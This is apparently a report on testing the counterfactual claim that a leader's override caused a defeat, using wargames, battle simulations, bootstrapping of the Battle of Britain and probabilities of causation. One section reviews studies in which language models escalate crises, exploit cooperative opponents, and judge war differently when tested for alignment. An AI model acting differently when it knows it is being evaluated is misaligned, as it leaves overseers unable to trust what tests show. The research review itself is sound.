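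If nothing similar was ever tried, officers can play out the plan in a wargame. In 1974 Paddy Griffith of the Royal Military Academy Sandhurst ran a game of the German invasion of England that Hitler prepared in 1940 and then shelved. Hitler did not override anyone by shelving it, since his admirals also doubted the plan, but the same method would work for a plan that a leader rejected against advice. According to Wargaming Miscellany (2021), the wargaming expert Peter Perla credits the game with showing that wargames can be a serious academic tool.

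StrategyPage's *Wargaming Seelöwe* describes a wargame with several dozen players and umpires, many of them veterans. Players and umpires could communicate only by simulated signals, so each commander knew only what he learned from messages. British and German officers played their own sides, using the known plans of 1940 and unpublished Admiralty weather records. The umpires came from both countries and included Adolf Galland, a German fighter ace, and Admiral Friedrich Ruge.

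In the most widely circulated summary of the 1974 Sandhurst wargame, about 90,000 Germans landed, the Royal Navy cut them off, and about 15,400 got back to France. *Operation Sea Lion (1974 Sandhurst Wargame)*, an online copy of this summary, says that it does not completely match the Daily Telegraph's report of May 1974 or Griffith's later notes, so the figures may be less reliable than their precision suggests. An inquiry that commissions a game should keep every order and umpire's ruling so that others can see how the result was reached.

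The great advantage of a wargame is that someone plays the enemy. A staff officer writing about a withdrawal may forget that the enemy can rush the bridges, but an opposing player won't. Wargames are therefore good at exposing obstacles the planners missed, such as how to supply an army across a sea the enemy controls. They give poor estimates of probability, though, because the results depend on what the players and umpires already believe. At Sandhurst, the players knew how 1940 had ended, and the umpires decided what each attack achieved based on their own views of air and sea power.

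One game is also only one result. Suppose a plan fails in all of *n* independent games. Its chance of success under the rules of the game could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

before that many failures became less than 5% likely. For one failed game this limit is 95%, which excludes almost nothing. For ten failed games it is about 26%. Few inquiries could afford to assemble several dozen officers ten times, and even then the result would depend on the rules and the umpires.

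### Rerunning a recorded battle: 73 Easting

A computer can simulate a battle many times. The best documented example is the battle of 73 Easting, in the Iraqi desert on 26 February 1991, where three troops of an American cavalry regiment attacked a larger brigade of the Iraqi Republican Guard in a sandstorm. The Americans destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire. Investigators collected data on the battlefield soon afterwards and questioned participants while showing them a reconstruction. From this evidence, analysts knew the position of each vehicle to within about a metre.

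In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) used these data to ask why American losses were so low. Among many other mistakes, the Iraqis parked their tanks behind loose piles of sand instead of digging them in, and their outposts gave no warning of the attack. The Americans had thermal sights that worked through the storm, and Iraqi crews had left their tanks for shelters because the Americans controlled the air. Biddle reported simulations in which he removed some of these factors and kept the rest of the battle the same.

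| Run | Iraqi mistakes | American advantages | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | Both | Both | 2 |
| A | Neither | Both | Almost 50 |
| B | No warning | Both | 5 |
| C | Exposed positions | Both | About 2 |
| D | Exposed positions | Air supremacy only | 39 |
| E | Both | Air supremacy only | 16 |
| F | Both | Neither | 40 |
| G | Both | Both, but a strung-out formation | More than 25 |

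In the simulation, correcting either Iraqi mistake alone hardly helped the Iraqis, but when both were corrected, the Americans lost more than 70% of their vehicles. So neither mistake by itself was a but-for cause of the small American losses, although the two together were. An investigator who tried only separate corrections would conclude that the mistakes didn't matter. Biddle's explanation is that advanced weapons are very effective against an enemy who makes mistakes, but achieve far less against one who makes few.

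The base case gives two American vehicle losses, close to the real figure of one, but this match is not evidence that the simulation handles surprise correctly. Biddle's run C, in which the Iraqis have warning, also gives about two. Christenson and Zirkle (1992), in *73 Easting Battle Replication*, describe an earlier version they built in a simulation program called Janus. They expected to have to adjust it, perhaps by leaving some Iraqi tanks empty, as some had been in the real battle, but vehicle losses matched closely even with every tank crewed.

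Ammunition use was a harder test for the simulation. The simulated American tanks fired 477 rounds, against 125 in the real battle. Christenson and Zirkle gave good reasons for the difference, including data that lacked the depleted uranium shells the Americans used, but they also showed that a simulation can match a battle's losses without matching the number of rounds fired. Their figures are averages of only three runs.

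The result of Run A depends on what "dug in" means. Biddle let Iraqi tanks stay completely hidden until they saw a target, then drive up to fire. The US Army's simulations, which kept the turrets exposed throughout, gave results much closer to his runs with one mistake corrected. Biddle also notes that the program gave Iraqi crews American levels of skill by default. His figure of almost 50 losses is therefore an estimate of what a very well-trained enemy might have done, not of what the same Iraqis would have done if they had been dug in.

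### Expert estimates

Campaigns rarely leave records as detailed as those from 73 Easting, so an inquiry will often have to ask experts for estimates. These can be badly wrong, as forecasts of American losses before the Gulf War were. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) cites a September 1990 report that the Joint Chiefs and the National Security Council expected 20,000 to 30,000 American dead and wounded. The real number was around 600. According to Biddle, the best published forecast was wrong by a factor of three, the next best by a factor of six, and most by more than ten. All of them were too high, so their average would have been too high as well.

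Structured elicitation is a way to find out which experts deserve trust. An organiser questions each expert separately and asks for ranges that should contain the true answer nine times in ten. Some of the questions are tests to which the organiser knows the answer and the experts don't. For the river case, the organiser might ask how long a particular corps took to withdraw across two bridges in an obscure campaign. If only four of an expert's ranges on ten test questions contain the right answer, the expert is far too confident, because someone whose 90% ranges were accurate would score that low less than once in a thousand times. The organiser can then give that expert's estimate of the rejected plan less weight.

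Test questions would probably not have prevented the forecasting errors of 1990. The obvious questions would have come from earlier wars, such as the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, and experts could have answered those well while still missing how new weapons would make Iraqi mistakes more deadly. A good score is therefore most reassuring when the rejected plan resembles the test cases, and much less so when the plan depended on something new. Experts should give the reasons for their estimates, because a wrong assumption, such as one about Iraqi crews, is easier to find in an argument than in a number.

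### Wargames played by language models

AI language models can play thousands of wargames in the time one human game takes. That would solve the problem of having too few games if the models behaved like the human players they replace. Most studies so far use invented crises. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) follows a 2024 design in which models act as nations, and adds measures of legal and moral risk. It also mentions WarAgent, a project that used models to replay the two World Wars.

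The results depend heavily on the model. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which models chose among 27 actions over a simulated 14-day crisis. Every model escalated at first, none later de-escalated, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in the escalation. In another comparison, with 400 scenarios, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) placed newer models in simulated nuclear crises and found tendencies strikingly similar to those in an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in simpler games. In that study, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it ruined them. An inquiry that tested the invasion of Cuba against a simulated Khrushchev might therefore get a different outcome from each company's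 model. Running thousands more games would measure the model's tendencies more precisely, but it would not reduce the uncertainty about how Khrushchev would have acted.

Comparisons with people are more useful, but they give little support for using models as stand-ins. *AI Arms and Influence* reports a 2024 study of a crisis between the United States and China, in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. The models were also very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario, and took little account of differences between opponents. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave six models and a group of MBA participants the same briefings and choices in four geopolitical simulations, then compared their decisions. This is the right kind of test, but close agreement would show only that a model can stand in for MBA participants, not for the Soviet high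 command in 1941.

The title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) raises another difficulty. If a model's judgments about war change when someone tests its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend), its choices in a research game may be a poor guide to its choices elsewhere.

Historical replays are a poor test of a model's ability to predict, because the text it learned from includes histories of the World Wars and the Cuban crisis. A model that steers a simulated 1914 into a world war may be repeating what it learned, so the match is no evidence that it can predict. A fairer test would use conflicts that happened after the model's training data ended, and would record the predictions in advance. Until models pass such tests, they are most useful for suggesting enemy responses that a human panel has overlooked. The panel still has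 to judge whether a real commander would have responded that way.

### What a simulation must do before its counterfactual counts

A simulation should first reproduce the real result without tuning, which means adjusting its settings until the output matches. Suppose an investigator thinks there is an even chance that a simulation is sound. A sound one would come close to the real result 80% of the time, and an unsound one 10% of the time. If it comes close without tuning, the probability that it is sound rises to

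0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89

If the analysts tuned the simulation, an unsound one might match 80% of the time, as often as a sound one, so a match leaves the probability that the simulation is sound at 50%. These figures are invented, but they show why a match after tuning is weak evidence. The simulation should also match several different results, such as losses, ammunition used and the time the battle took, since the 73 Easting simulation matched the losses but not the number of tank rounds used.

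The simulation should then predict the results of other battles with its settings unchanged, and Biddle mentions two good candidates. At Medina Ridge, an American brigade destroyed the Iraqi tanks facing it in 40 minutes without losing a soldier. At the Army's training centre in California, a practice enemy with simulated Soviet tanks almost always beat American units that had the same modern tanks that won in Iraq. A simulation that got both right would be hard to dismiss. Biddle used the two as evidence for his explanation, but all the simulation runs he reported were of 73 Easting.

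Finally, analysts should change one thing at a time to know what caused a difference. For an override, that change is the leader's decision, and everything that would have followed from it must be free to change too. Christenson and Zirkle found that in clear weather the two sides would have lost nearly equal numbers of vehicles. They added that this result could not be applied to the real battle, since American commanders would then have used aircraft and smoke and changed their tactics. Biddle kept the Americans' movements fixed and checked this with Captain H. R. McMaster, who led one of the three troops and said that his plan would have been the same. His answer supports the assumption for the start of the attack, but a unit that had lost half its vehicles might well have stopped. After the single changes, analysts should try combinations, since correcting one Iraqi mistake at a time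 did not show the effect of correcting both.

Simulations of whole campaigns, such as an advance on Moscow in September 1941, have poorer data than simulations of the Battle of 73 Easting, so their counterfactuals deserve less weight even if the simulations pass validation. Resampling the recorded days of a campaign, as researchers have done for the Battle of Britain, avoids the need to model every weapon.

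The table ranks the sources from strongest to weakest, assuming investigators have used each one carefully. An inquiry should use several, because they have different weaknesses. For example, investigators can use enemy records to correct the forces assumed in a wargame, and use the wargame to work out what to look for in the records.

| Source | Strongest verdict it can carry | What it leaves open |
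|---|---|---|
| Enemy records from before the decision | "The plan relied on a false belief about the enemy" | How the enemy would have reacted |
| Similar plans tried elsewhere | "The plan would probably have failed, as close equivalents did" | Whether the cases are similar enough |
| A simulation that has passed all three tests | "This change would probably have altered this battle" | The rest of the campaign |
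| Experts with good scores on test questions | "The chance of success was roughly 30%" | Anything the test cases did not include |
| Wargames with human players | "The plan had a weakness that its authors missed" | How likely that weakness was to matter |
| Wargames played by language models | "Here is an enemy reply worth considering" | Whether any real commander would have made it |

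## Estimating the probability that the override caused the defeat

Suppose the inquiry's experts in the river case put the chance of losing the army at 60% if it held the town and 30% if it withdrew. The order to hold doubled the risk. The two percentages set limits on the probability that the order caused the loss, but they don't prove that it did. Working out those limits takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Finding good percentages is much harder, and a group of mathematicians and historians has tried to do so for the Battle of Britain.

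### The switch to London

In the summer of 1940 the Luftwaffe tried to win control of the air over southern England from the Royal Air Force's Fighter Command so that a German army could cross the Channel. In July and early August it mostly attacked shipping and the coast. From 24 August it concentrated more and more on airfields, and on 7 September it made London its main target. By October it was bombing mainly at night, Fighter Command was growing stronger, and Hitler had postponed the invasion. Many historians, and some who fought in the battle, consider the switch to London a crucial error because it relieved the pressure on the airfields.

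By most accounts, the commanders of the two main air fleets disagreed about the switch to London, with Field Marshal Hugo Sperrle wanting to keep attacking the airfields and Field Marshal Albert Kesselring wanting to attack London. Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, sided with Kesselring. *Bootstrapping the Battle of Britain* (Fagan, Horwood and colleagues, 2020) goes further and describes a German consensus in favour of London. The Luftwaffe wrongly assumed that Fighter Command had already pulled back north of the Thames, and London was the one target Fighter Command would have to come up and defend. At most, Göring overrode Sperrle. The method for estimating what the decision changed is the same whether or not it counts as an override.

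### Resampling the days of a battle

Statisticians use bootstrapping to estimate how much a result could have varied by chance when they have only one set of data. They create new sets by drawing at random from the original. The University of York's *Mathematicians put famous Battle of Britain “what if” scenarios to the test* (2020) compares this to a lotto machine with one ball for each day of the battle. You draw a ball, note what happened that day, put it back, and repeat until you have as many days as the real campaign. Some days come up several times and others never do. Doing this 10,000 times produces 10,000 alternative campaigns, all made of days that really happened.

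Fagan and colleagues compiled a record of each day from 10 July to 31 October 1940, with the aircraft each side lost, the British pilots killed, missing or wounded, the main German target and the weather. They measured Fighter Command's strength in pilots. Britain was building about 400 fighters a month, enough for every pilot it had, but was training only about 260 new fighter pilots a month. Their formula is:

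strength = 1,259 + (0.85 × 11 × days elapsed) − pilots lost

Fighter Command had 1,259 pilots at the start, and an average of 11 new ones joined each day. Each newcomer counts as 0.85 of an experienced pilot because one squadron with good figures lost 33% of its novices within a month, compared with 22% of its experienced pilots. By this formula, Fighter Command grew on any day when it lost nine pilots or fewer.

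No single event would have marked the defeat of Fighter Command, so Fagan and colleagues defined German success in the simulation as the point at which Germany would have launched the invasion. The barges needed the weak tides that come around each half moon, which limited landings to within three days of 8 September, 24 September or 8 October. In the simulation, Germany invades if Fighter Command's strength stays below a critical number of pilots from 15 days before a possible landing date until five days before it. Otherwise the British win. The simulated campaigns end on 6 October, after 89 days.

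Nobody knows the critical number, the number of pilots to which Fighter Command had to shrink before the Germans would invade, and historians disagree about how close the Germans came. Fagan and colleagues therefore worked backwards from the views of three imaginary historians. The first gives the British a 50% chance of winning. The second thinks they had a modest margin and gives them 84%. The third thinks a German victory was very unlikely and gives the British 97.7%. (On a bell curve, 84% and 97.7% correspond to margins of one and two standard deviations.) The researchers resampled the real battle 100,000 times to find the critical number that would make each historian right. It was 1,437.5 pilots for the first, 1,383 for the second and 1,328.5 for the third.

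To simulate a campaign without the switch, the researchers changed how often each kind of day came up, so they call the method weighted bootstrapping. The last 30 of the real campaign's 89 days came after the switch. The 19 days before it consisted of a five-day lull and two weeks of attacks that concentrated increasingly on airfields. In the counterfactual campaign, the computer draws no London days, and days drawn from that 19-day period fill 49 days instead of 19. The three critical numbers stay the same, so any change in the result comes from the mix of days.

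### What the simulations found

The columns give the British chance of victory for each of the three historians.

| Campaign | Coin toss | Modest margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fought | 50% | 84% | 97.7% |
| No switch to London | 9.1% | 31.2% | 63.7% |
| London never attacked, more attacks on airfields | 1.1% | 9.0% | 33.6% |
| Start three weeks earlier | 0.3% | 3.8% | 18.0% |
| Earlier start and no switch | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
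| Earlier start and more attacks on airfields | almost 0 | 0.01% | 0.4% |

Someone who thinks the real battle was a coin toss should conclude that the Germans would very probably have won the air battle if they had not switched targets. Someone who thinks the British were safe should still think the Germans slightly more likely than not to have won. Fagan and colleagues argue that the fall in the British chances is more informative than any single percentage, because changing the starting belief moves the chances with and without the switch in the same direction. The University of York's news release gives the British a 34% chance if the Germans had both started earlier and attacked airfields more, but in the paper that figure is for the airfield attacks alone, and the combination gives 0.4%.

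Starting earlier would have helped the Germans more than anything they did about London, but they had no realistic chance to do so. They were still fighting in France for most of June, and the Luftwaffe lost 1,428 aircraft in that campaign, about half its operational strength.

*Quantifying War* (Fagan 2020), a doctoral thesis that develops the same work, adds simulations in which the Luftwaffe attacks only one kind of target. Attacking only London gives roughly the average result of the real battle. Attacking only airfields gives a far better result for the Germans, and attacking only shipping and the coast gives a much worse one. The switch to London therefore hurt the Germans because the airfield attacks it replaced had gone unusually well. The Luftwaffe might have gained more by attacking coastal targets less often, since they were its main objective on 47 days, compared with 16 for airfields.

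### What the simulations leave out

A bootstrap treats each day as independent of the others. That assumption is nearly always false on land, where an army that loses a hill one day starts the next day without it. It is more reasonable for an air battle like the Battle of Britain, in which both sides flew from much the same bases every day. Fagan's thesis tested the assumption and found no significant trend in British pilot losses within any phase of the battle except the last, after the Germans switched to bombing London.

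However, the evidence about airfields is thin. The simulated campaign without the switch uses 19 days of records, five of them from a lull, to represent 49 days. If the Luftwaffe did well in the other two weeks for reasons that would not have lasted, the simulation extends that success for another month.

The simulated British never react to the longer attack on their airfields. Fighter Command could have withdrawn gradually beyond the Thames or brought in more of the many fighters stationed elsewhere in Britain. Fagan and colleagues accept that they cannot know what it would have done, which is again the problem of cotenability. The definition of victory also leaves out German losses, so the simulated Luftwaffe can keep up the attacks of late August however many aircraft it loses. Both omissions probably make the British chances without the switch look worse than they were.

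The method also cannot produce any event that did not occur in the real battle. No real raid destroyed a headquarters, so no simulated raid does, and simulated commanders never use new tactics.

Fagan and colleagues showed how the method can mislead by changing the proportion of clear days to match more typical weather. The British chance of victory rose from 50% to 58%. But the weather had differed between phases of the battle, so changing the mix of weather also meant drawing more days from certain phases. They thought this probably explained almost all of the rise. A user who had not checked for the connection could not have seen the problem in the output.

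The critical numbers depend on statistical choices too. Fagan's thesis used several methods to calculate the level below which pilot strength would fall in only one simulated battle in 40. The method used for the main results gave about 1,331 pilots. The alternatives gave from 1,195 to 1,384, but each had problems of its own, so Fagan kept the original. The figures of 9.1%, 31.2% and 63.7% are best read as rough, despite the decimal places.

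### The probability of necessity

These simulations give one chance of British victory with the switch and another without it, just as the experts in the river case gave two chances of losing the army. The next step is to turn such a pair into the probability of necessity, the chance that the disaster would not have occurred without the override. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines this probability only for cases in which both the cause and the event occurred, which in the river case means armies that held and were lost.

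Imagine 100 armies that are all in the real army's position, as far as the investigator can tell. Sixty would be lost if they all held, and 30 if they all withdrew. Let *x* be the number that would be lost if they held but saved if they withdrew. The sizes of the other groups follow by subtraction.

| | Saved if it withdraws | Lost if it withdraws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost if it holds | *x* | 60 − *x* | 60 |
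| Saved if it holds | 70 − *x* | *x* − 30 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

No group can contain fewer than zero armies, so *x* must be between 30 and 60. The real army held and was lost, so it is one of the 60 in the top row. The order caused the loss if the army is also one of the *x*. The probability of that is *x*/60, which is between 50% and 100%.

*The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) uses the same kind of table for a woman whose headache went away after she took aspirin. If 30% of people recover with aspirin and 12% without it, the probability that the aspirin cured her is between 60% and 100%. Even a perfect trial with millions of patients could not narrow that range by itself, because nobody can observe the same person with and without the drug.

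For any case, let p1 be the chance of the outcome given the decision, and p0 the chance of the same outcome without it. The limits are:

lower bound = (p1 − p0) / p1

upper bound = (1 − p0) / p1

If the lower bound comes out negative, it becomes 0, and if the upper bound comes out above 1, it becomes 1.

Now suppose that the army by the river had a 95% chance of being lost if it held and a 90% chance if it withdrew. The probability that the order to hold caused the loss is then at least 0.05/0.95, or about 5%, and at most 0.10/0.95, or about 11%. The order made the loss slightly more likely, but it very probably did not cause it. Withdrawing would have saved only ten of every 100 such armies, so at most ten of the 95 lost by holding were lost because of the order.

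Tian and Pearl show that the lower bound is the exact probability if we also assume that the cause never prevents the outcome. In the river case, this would mean that holding never saves an army that withdrawing would have lost, so the bottom right group is empty, *x* is 30 and the probability is exactly 50%. The assumption is often reasonable for a poison but seldom safe for an override, because an army that stays put may avoid an ambush on the road. Dawid and colleagues add that no data could settle whether the assumption is true, since it concerns the outcomes of both choices in the same case.

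### How the leader came to choose

The formula assumes no confounding, meaning that the investigator can learn nothing from the leader's choice about the army's chances beyond what p1 and p0 already include. Tian and Pearl show how much this assumption can matter with an invented lawsuit over a man who chose to take a drug and died. In a trial that assigned the drug at random, 16 in 1,000 people died with it and 14 in 1,000 without it, which gives a lower bound of only 12.5% on the probability that the drug caused his death.

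The court also has records of 2,000 people who decided for themselves whether to take the drug. Of the 1,000 who took it, two died, and of the 1,000 who did not, 28 died. Those 28 deaths alone amount to 14 per 1,000 people in the whole group, which is exactly the death rate expected if nobody had taken the drug. None of the takers would therefore have died without it, so the drug must have killed the two who did die, and the probability of necessity is 100%. In this example, terminally ill patients avoided the drug, which the court could not have learned from the trial alone.

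Leaders don't override their staffs at random either. Suppose p1 comes from a list of past battles in which leaders refused a withdrawal. If they mostly refused when the bridges were already under fire, many of those armies were in worse trouble than the one by the river, and the estimated danger of holding will be too high. The estimates should be for this army in its own situation, as far as the records allow. Unlike the panel that judged the decision, the investigator can also use facts that nobody knew at the time, such as where the enemy's tanks were.

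### Was the switch to London necessary for the German failure?

Fagan and colleagues did not calculate a probability of necessity. The ranges below are this report's own calculations from their results. The outcome is a British victory as they define it, so p1 is its probability in the real battle and p0 is its probability without the switch.

| Belief about the real battle | p1 | p0 | Probability that the switch was necessary |
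|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 9.1% | 82–100% |
| Modest British margin | 84% | 31.2% | 63–82% |
| Large British margin | 97.7% | 63.7% | 35–37% |

A historian who thinks the battle was close should believe that the switch probably cost the Germans the air battle, while one who thinks the British were nearly certain to win should believe that it probably did not. The simulations don't show which of them is right. Fagan and colleagues have argued in other work that the margin was not so narrow, because Britain produced so many fighters and had many others stationed outside the battle, which puts them nearer the bottom of the table than the top.

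The ranges assume that the simulations estimate the two chances correctly and that the Germans' reasons for switching give no further evidence about how continued attacks on airfields would have gone. They would be wrong if, for example, the Luftwaffe switched partly because the airfields were becoming harder to hit. The ranges also cover only the failure to win control of the air. An invasion might still have failed if the Luftwaffe had won, because the Royal Navy was ready to oppose it.

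The verdict could change if p0, the British chance of winning without the switch, was higher than the estimated 31.2%. For the historian who believes in a modest margin, the lower bound on the probability that the override caused the defeat drops to 50% if p0 was 42%. The whole range falls below 50% only if p0 was more than 58%. A British commander who pulled his squadrons back in time might well have raised p0 to 42%, but a value above 58% would require the simulations to be badly wrong.

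### Narrowing the range

Fifty to 100% is a wide range, but an inquiry can narrow it by finding out more about the circumstances. Suppose the river army's fate depended on the weather, and low cloud and clear skies were equally likely. Under low cloud, the army's aircraft couldn't help it hold its position, but enemy aircraft couldn't attack it on the road. In clear weather, both sides' aircraft could fly.

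| Weather | Lost if it holds | Lost if it withdraws | Probability that the order caused the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cloud | 80% | 10% | 88–100% |
| Clear | 40% | 50% | 0–100% |
| Investigator doesn't know | 60% | 30% | 58–100% |

If the weather log shows low cloud, the inquiry can be quite sure that the order caused the loss, but if it shows clear skies, the inquiry can say almost nothing. Even if the log is missing, knowing how much the weather mattered raises the lower bound from 50% to 58%. Under low cloud, the order must have caused the loss of at least 70 armies in 100, and in clear weather the minimum is zero. The average is 35, which is 58% of the 60 lost. Dawid and colleagues explain this result in its general form.

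Evidence about the steps between a decision and its result can lower the upper bound. In one of Dawid and colleagues' examples, the whole effect of a treatment passes through a single intermediate step, and data on that step narrowed the range from 60–100% to 60–76%. In the river case, the step might be whether the enemy reached the bridges before the army did. Such data don't always help. In another of their examples, the simpler calculation that left out the intermediate step gave a tighter bound.

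Defeats also come in degrees, and an inquiry may want to know whether an override turned a costly retreat into the loss of a whole army. Shu, Lei and Li (2026), in *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge*, extend this kind of narrowing to outcomes with more than two values. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) covers outcomes measured on a scale, such as the number of men lost, and finds that even a weak assumption can narrow the limits a good deal. One such assumption is that a case which would do well under one option would tend to do well under the other. An inquiry could defend it for two armies of different quality, since the better army would probably both hold and retreat more successfully.

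All these limits treat p1 and p0 as known. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) notes that any uncertainty about them adds to the uncertainty the range already expresses. If the experts in the river case agree on 60% for holding but give anything from 20% to 40% for withdrawing, the lower bound ranges from 67% down to 33%. The inquiry should then report 33–100%, along with the experts' disagreement about withdrawing.

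### "More likely than not"

A civil court typically asks whether causation is more probable than not, which means a probability of causation above 50% (Murtas, Dawid and Musio, 2017, *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis*). An inquiry can borrow this standard, but it will usually have a range instead of a single figure. If the whole range is above 50%, the override probably caused the defeat, and if the whole range is below 50%, it probably did not. If the range includes 50%, the evidence does not decide the question, and the inquiry should say so.

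By this standard, the switch to London probably caused the German failure if one starts by assuming even odds or a modest British advantage, and probably did not if one assumes a large British advantage. The river case is undecided because the probability could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Dawid and colleagues sympathize with a judge who has to rule when the best available answer is between 40% and 80%.

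Courts have often found causation when the relative risk, p1 divided by p0, is more than 2. The lower bound is then above 50%, so this shortcut is safe as long as there is no confounding. But a relative risk below 2 does not show that causation is unlikely. Suppose the chance of losing the army was 30% if it held and 20% if it withdrew. The relative risk is only 1.5, but the probability that the order caused the loss could be anything from 33% to 100%. In the almost hopeless campaign, the order is ruled out as the probable cause because the upper bound is 11%, not because the relative risk is about 1.06.

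*Causality and Association* (2007) discusses why lawyers can be uneasy about such reasoning. It compares the shortcut to a well-known puzzle in which an unidentified taxi injures someone, and taxis in the area are three times as likely to be blue as yellow. The chance that the taxi was blue is 75%, but many people would hesitate to make the blue company pay on that basis alone. For the same reason, a historian should hesitate to rely on a general statistic about armies whose leaders refused to withdraw. Applied mechanically, it would lead to blaming every leader who gave such an order and lost, whatever had happened on the ground. Wherever it can, the inquiry should base its percentages on evidence about this army, such as the weather log and the position of the enemy's tanks.

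### Defeats with more than one cause

The but-for test can fail when two causes duplicate each other. Suppose that on 2 March the army's own engineers blew up one of the two bridges by mistake, and that the other could not have carried the army across in time. Under the but-for test, the leader's order did not cause the loss, because the army could not have withdrawn even if he had agreed. The engineers' mistake did not cause it either, because the leader would not have let the army use the bridges. Each has a probability of necessity of zero, even though the army would have escaped if neither had happened.

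An inquiry that tested each act separately would clear everyone, so it should also test the acts together, as Biddle did with the two Iraqi mistakes at 73 Easting. It should report that the loss would still have happened without the order alone or without the demolition alone, but would not have happened without both. How much responsibility each person bears is a separate question.

More than one act can also be necessary for the defeat. Suppose the army could have escaped over the bridges on 3 March and could still have broken out on 10 March, but the leader refused both times. If the leader had agreed either time, the army would have been saved, so each refusal has a probability of necessity of 100%, and the two add up to 200%. Dawid and colleagues point out that such causes don't exclude one another, so their probabilities can add up to more than 100%. They also advise saying "a cause"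 instead of "the cause". For the same reason, these probabilities shouldn't be read as shares of the blame.

The Battle of Britain figures follow the same pattern. For the historian who believes in a large British margin, the probability that the switch to London was necessary for the German failure is 35–37%. The same calculation gives 82–84% for the failure to start three weeks earlier, so the two total well over 100%. Critics who call the switch "the" mistake that saved Britain leave out the late start. On these figures, the late start was more than twice as likely to have been necessary, though the Germans could hardly have avoided it.

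Tian and Pearl warn that a single probability of necessity is too crude when a cause works through several stages. The second refusal, on 10 March, arose only because the leader had refused on 3 March, and whether a breakout would have worked depended on what the enemy had done between the two dates. An investigator should estimate p1 and p0 separately for each decision, as things stood when the leader made it, and state which later decisions they assume would have stayed the same.

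## Dividing blame between the leader, the commanders and others

Suppose the inquiry into the river case has established that the army would have escaped if the leader had let it withdraw. The probability of necessity is then 100% for his order, but it may be 100% for other acts too. If the intelligence chief had handed over his report on the tank divisions, the leader would have agreed to withdraw. If the chief of staff had not assured him in private that the bridges were safe, he would have read the staff's paper more carefully and also agreed. All three men helped to cause the loss, but which of them deserves the most blame depends on what each knew, what else he could have done, and who had the right to decide.

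### Five steps for tracing a failure

In *Military Misfortunes* (1990), the political scientist Eliot Cohen and the historian John Gooch look for the causes of defeat in whole organisations, not only in one bad general. In a review essay of the same title, the historian Doughty explains their method and shows how they applied it to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor.

| Step | Pearl Harbor, 1941 |
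|---|---|
| 1. Name the failure | The Americans did not put up a stout defence |
| 2. Find the critical tasks left undone | Passing on warnings, setting the right level of alert, coordinating |
| 3. Analyse what each layer of command contributed | What each headquarters did or failed to do about each task |
| 4. Build a matrix | One row for each layer, one column for each task |
| 5. Trace the pathway that led to the misfortune | It runs mainly through the failure to coordinate |

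The method makes the investigator look at every layer, including those nobody has accused. But Doughty thinks it oversimplifies. The analysis depends on first deciding what failed, and people who disagree about that will trace different pathways. He also finds the book's three basic kinds of failure (to learn, to anticipate and to adapt) as broad as a pathologist's choice between poor health, accident and suicide. In the chapter on Korea, Cohen and Gooch credit the US Marines' better performance in the retreat of 1950 to their emphasis on basic skills. They mention only as an afterthought that the Marines were fresh, nearly at full strength and close to a port.

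The method can also understate individuals' responsibility. In the book's own matrix for Gallipoli in 1915, the main pathways start with the commanders, yet Cohen and Gooch conclude that the organisation was at fault.

### The British expedition to Greece

In early 1941 Greece was holding off an Italian invasion, and German troops were gathering in Romania to attack Greece from the north. Britain had guaranteed Greece's security in 1939 and had just beaten the Italians in eastern Libya, so it had some troops to offer. Churchill hoped to unite Greece, Yugoslavia and Turkey in a front against Germany. He sent his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, to the region with General Sir John Dill, the professional head of the army.

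*The Greeks Accept the British Offer*, a chapter of the British official history, describes what followed. Dill had believed any force sent to Greece would be lost, but he changed his mind after talks in Cairo with General Sir Archibald Wavell, the commander in the Middle East, and the naval and air commanders. Before the party flew on to Athens, Churchill cabled Eden: "Do not consider yourselves obligated to a Greek enterprise". He told them to say so if they felt in their hearts that it would be another fiasco like Norway, and added that they knew how valuable success would be.

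On 22 February the British and Greeks agreed to defend the Aliakmon line, a mountain position west of Salonika. The British understood that the Greeks would start moving troops back to it at once. When Eden and Dill returned on 2 March, General Alexandros Papagos, the Greek commander, had not moved any troops because he was waiting to hear what Yugoslavia would do. *The Aliakmon line*, a study of the misunderstanding, explains that the Greeks were reluctant to abandon Salonika while there was any hope of Yugoslav help. Papagos could now offer about 20 battalions for the line instead of 35.

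The chiefs of staff in London thought the hazards had greatly increased but did not feel able to question the advice of the men on the spot. Churchill warned Eden that the War Cabinet might call off the expedition. Eden, Dill and the three commanders-in-chief still supported it, and the War Cabinet approved it on 7 March. The Germans attacked on 6 April, and by the end of the month the navy had evacuated about 50,000 men. According to Stubbs, in *Politics and Military Advice*, the British lost 903 killed, 1,250 wounded, 13,958 prisoners and 209 aircraft.

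If the failure is that Britain sent a force too weak to hold the line, the matrix might look like this, based on the official history and Stubbs.

| Layer | Judging the odds | Agreeing a plan with the Greeks | Providing air cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| War Cabinet and chiefs of staff | Had doubts but deferred to the men on the spot | Approved the force in February, before the Greeks had begun to move | Did not realise until April how few of the aircraft they had sent had arrived |
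| Eden and Dill | Told London there was a fair chance of stopping the Germans | Got Papagos's signature only on 4 March | Eden passed on the air commander's worries and went ahead |
| Wavell and the air commander, Longmore | Wavell set aside warnings from his planners and his intelligence chief | Wavell thought the withdrawal was settled | Longmore kept his doubts from the Greeks at the February meeting |
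| Greek command | Papagos admitted that he had too few troops further forward | Waited for Yugoslavia | Was slow to improve its airfields |

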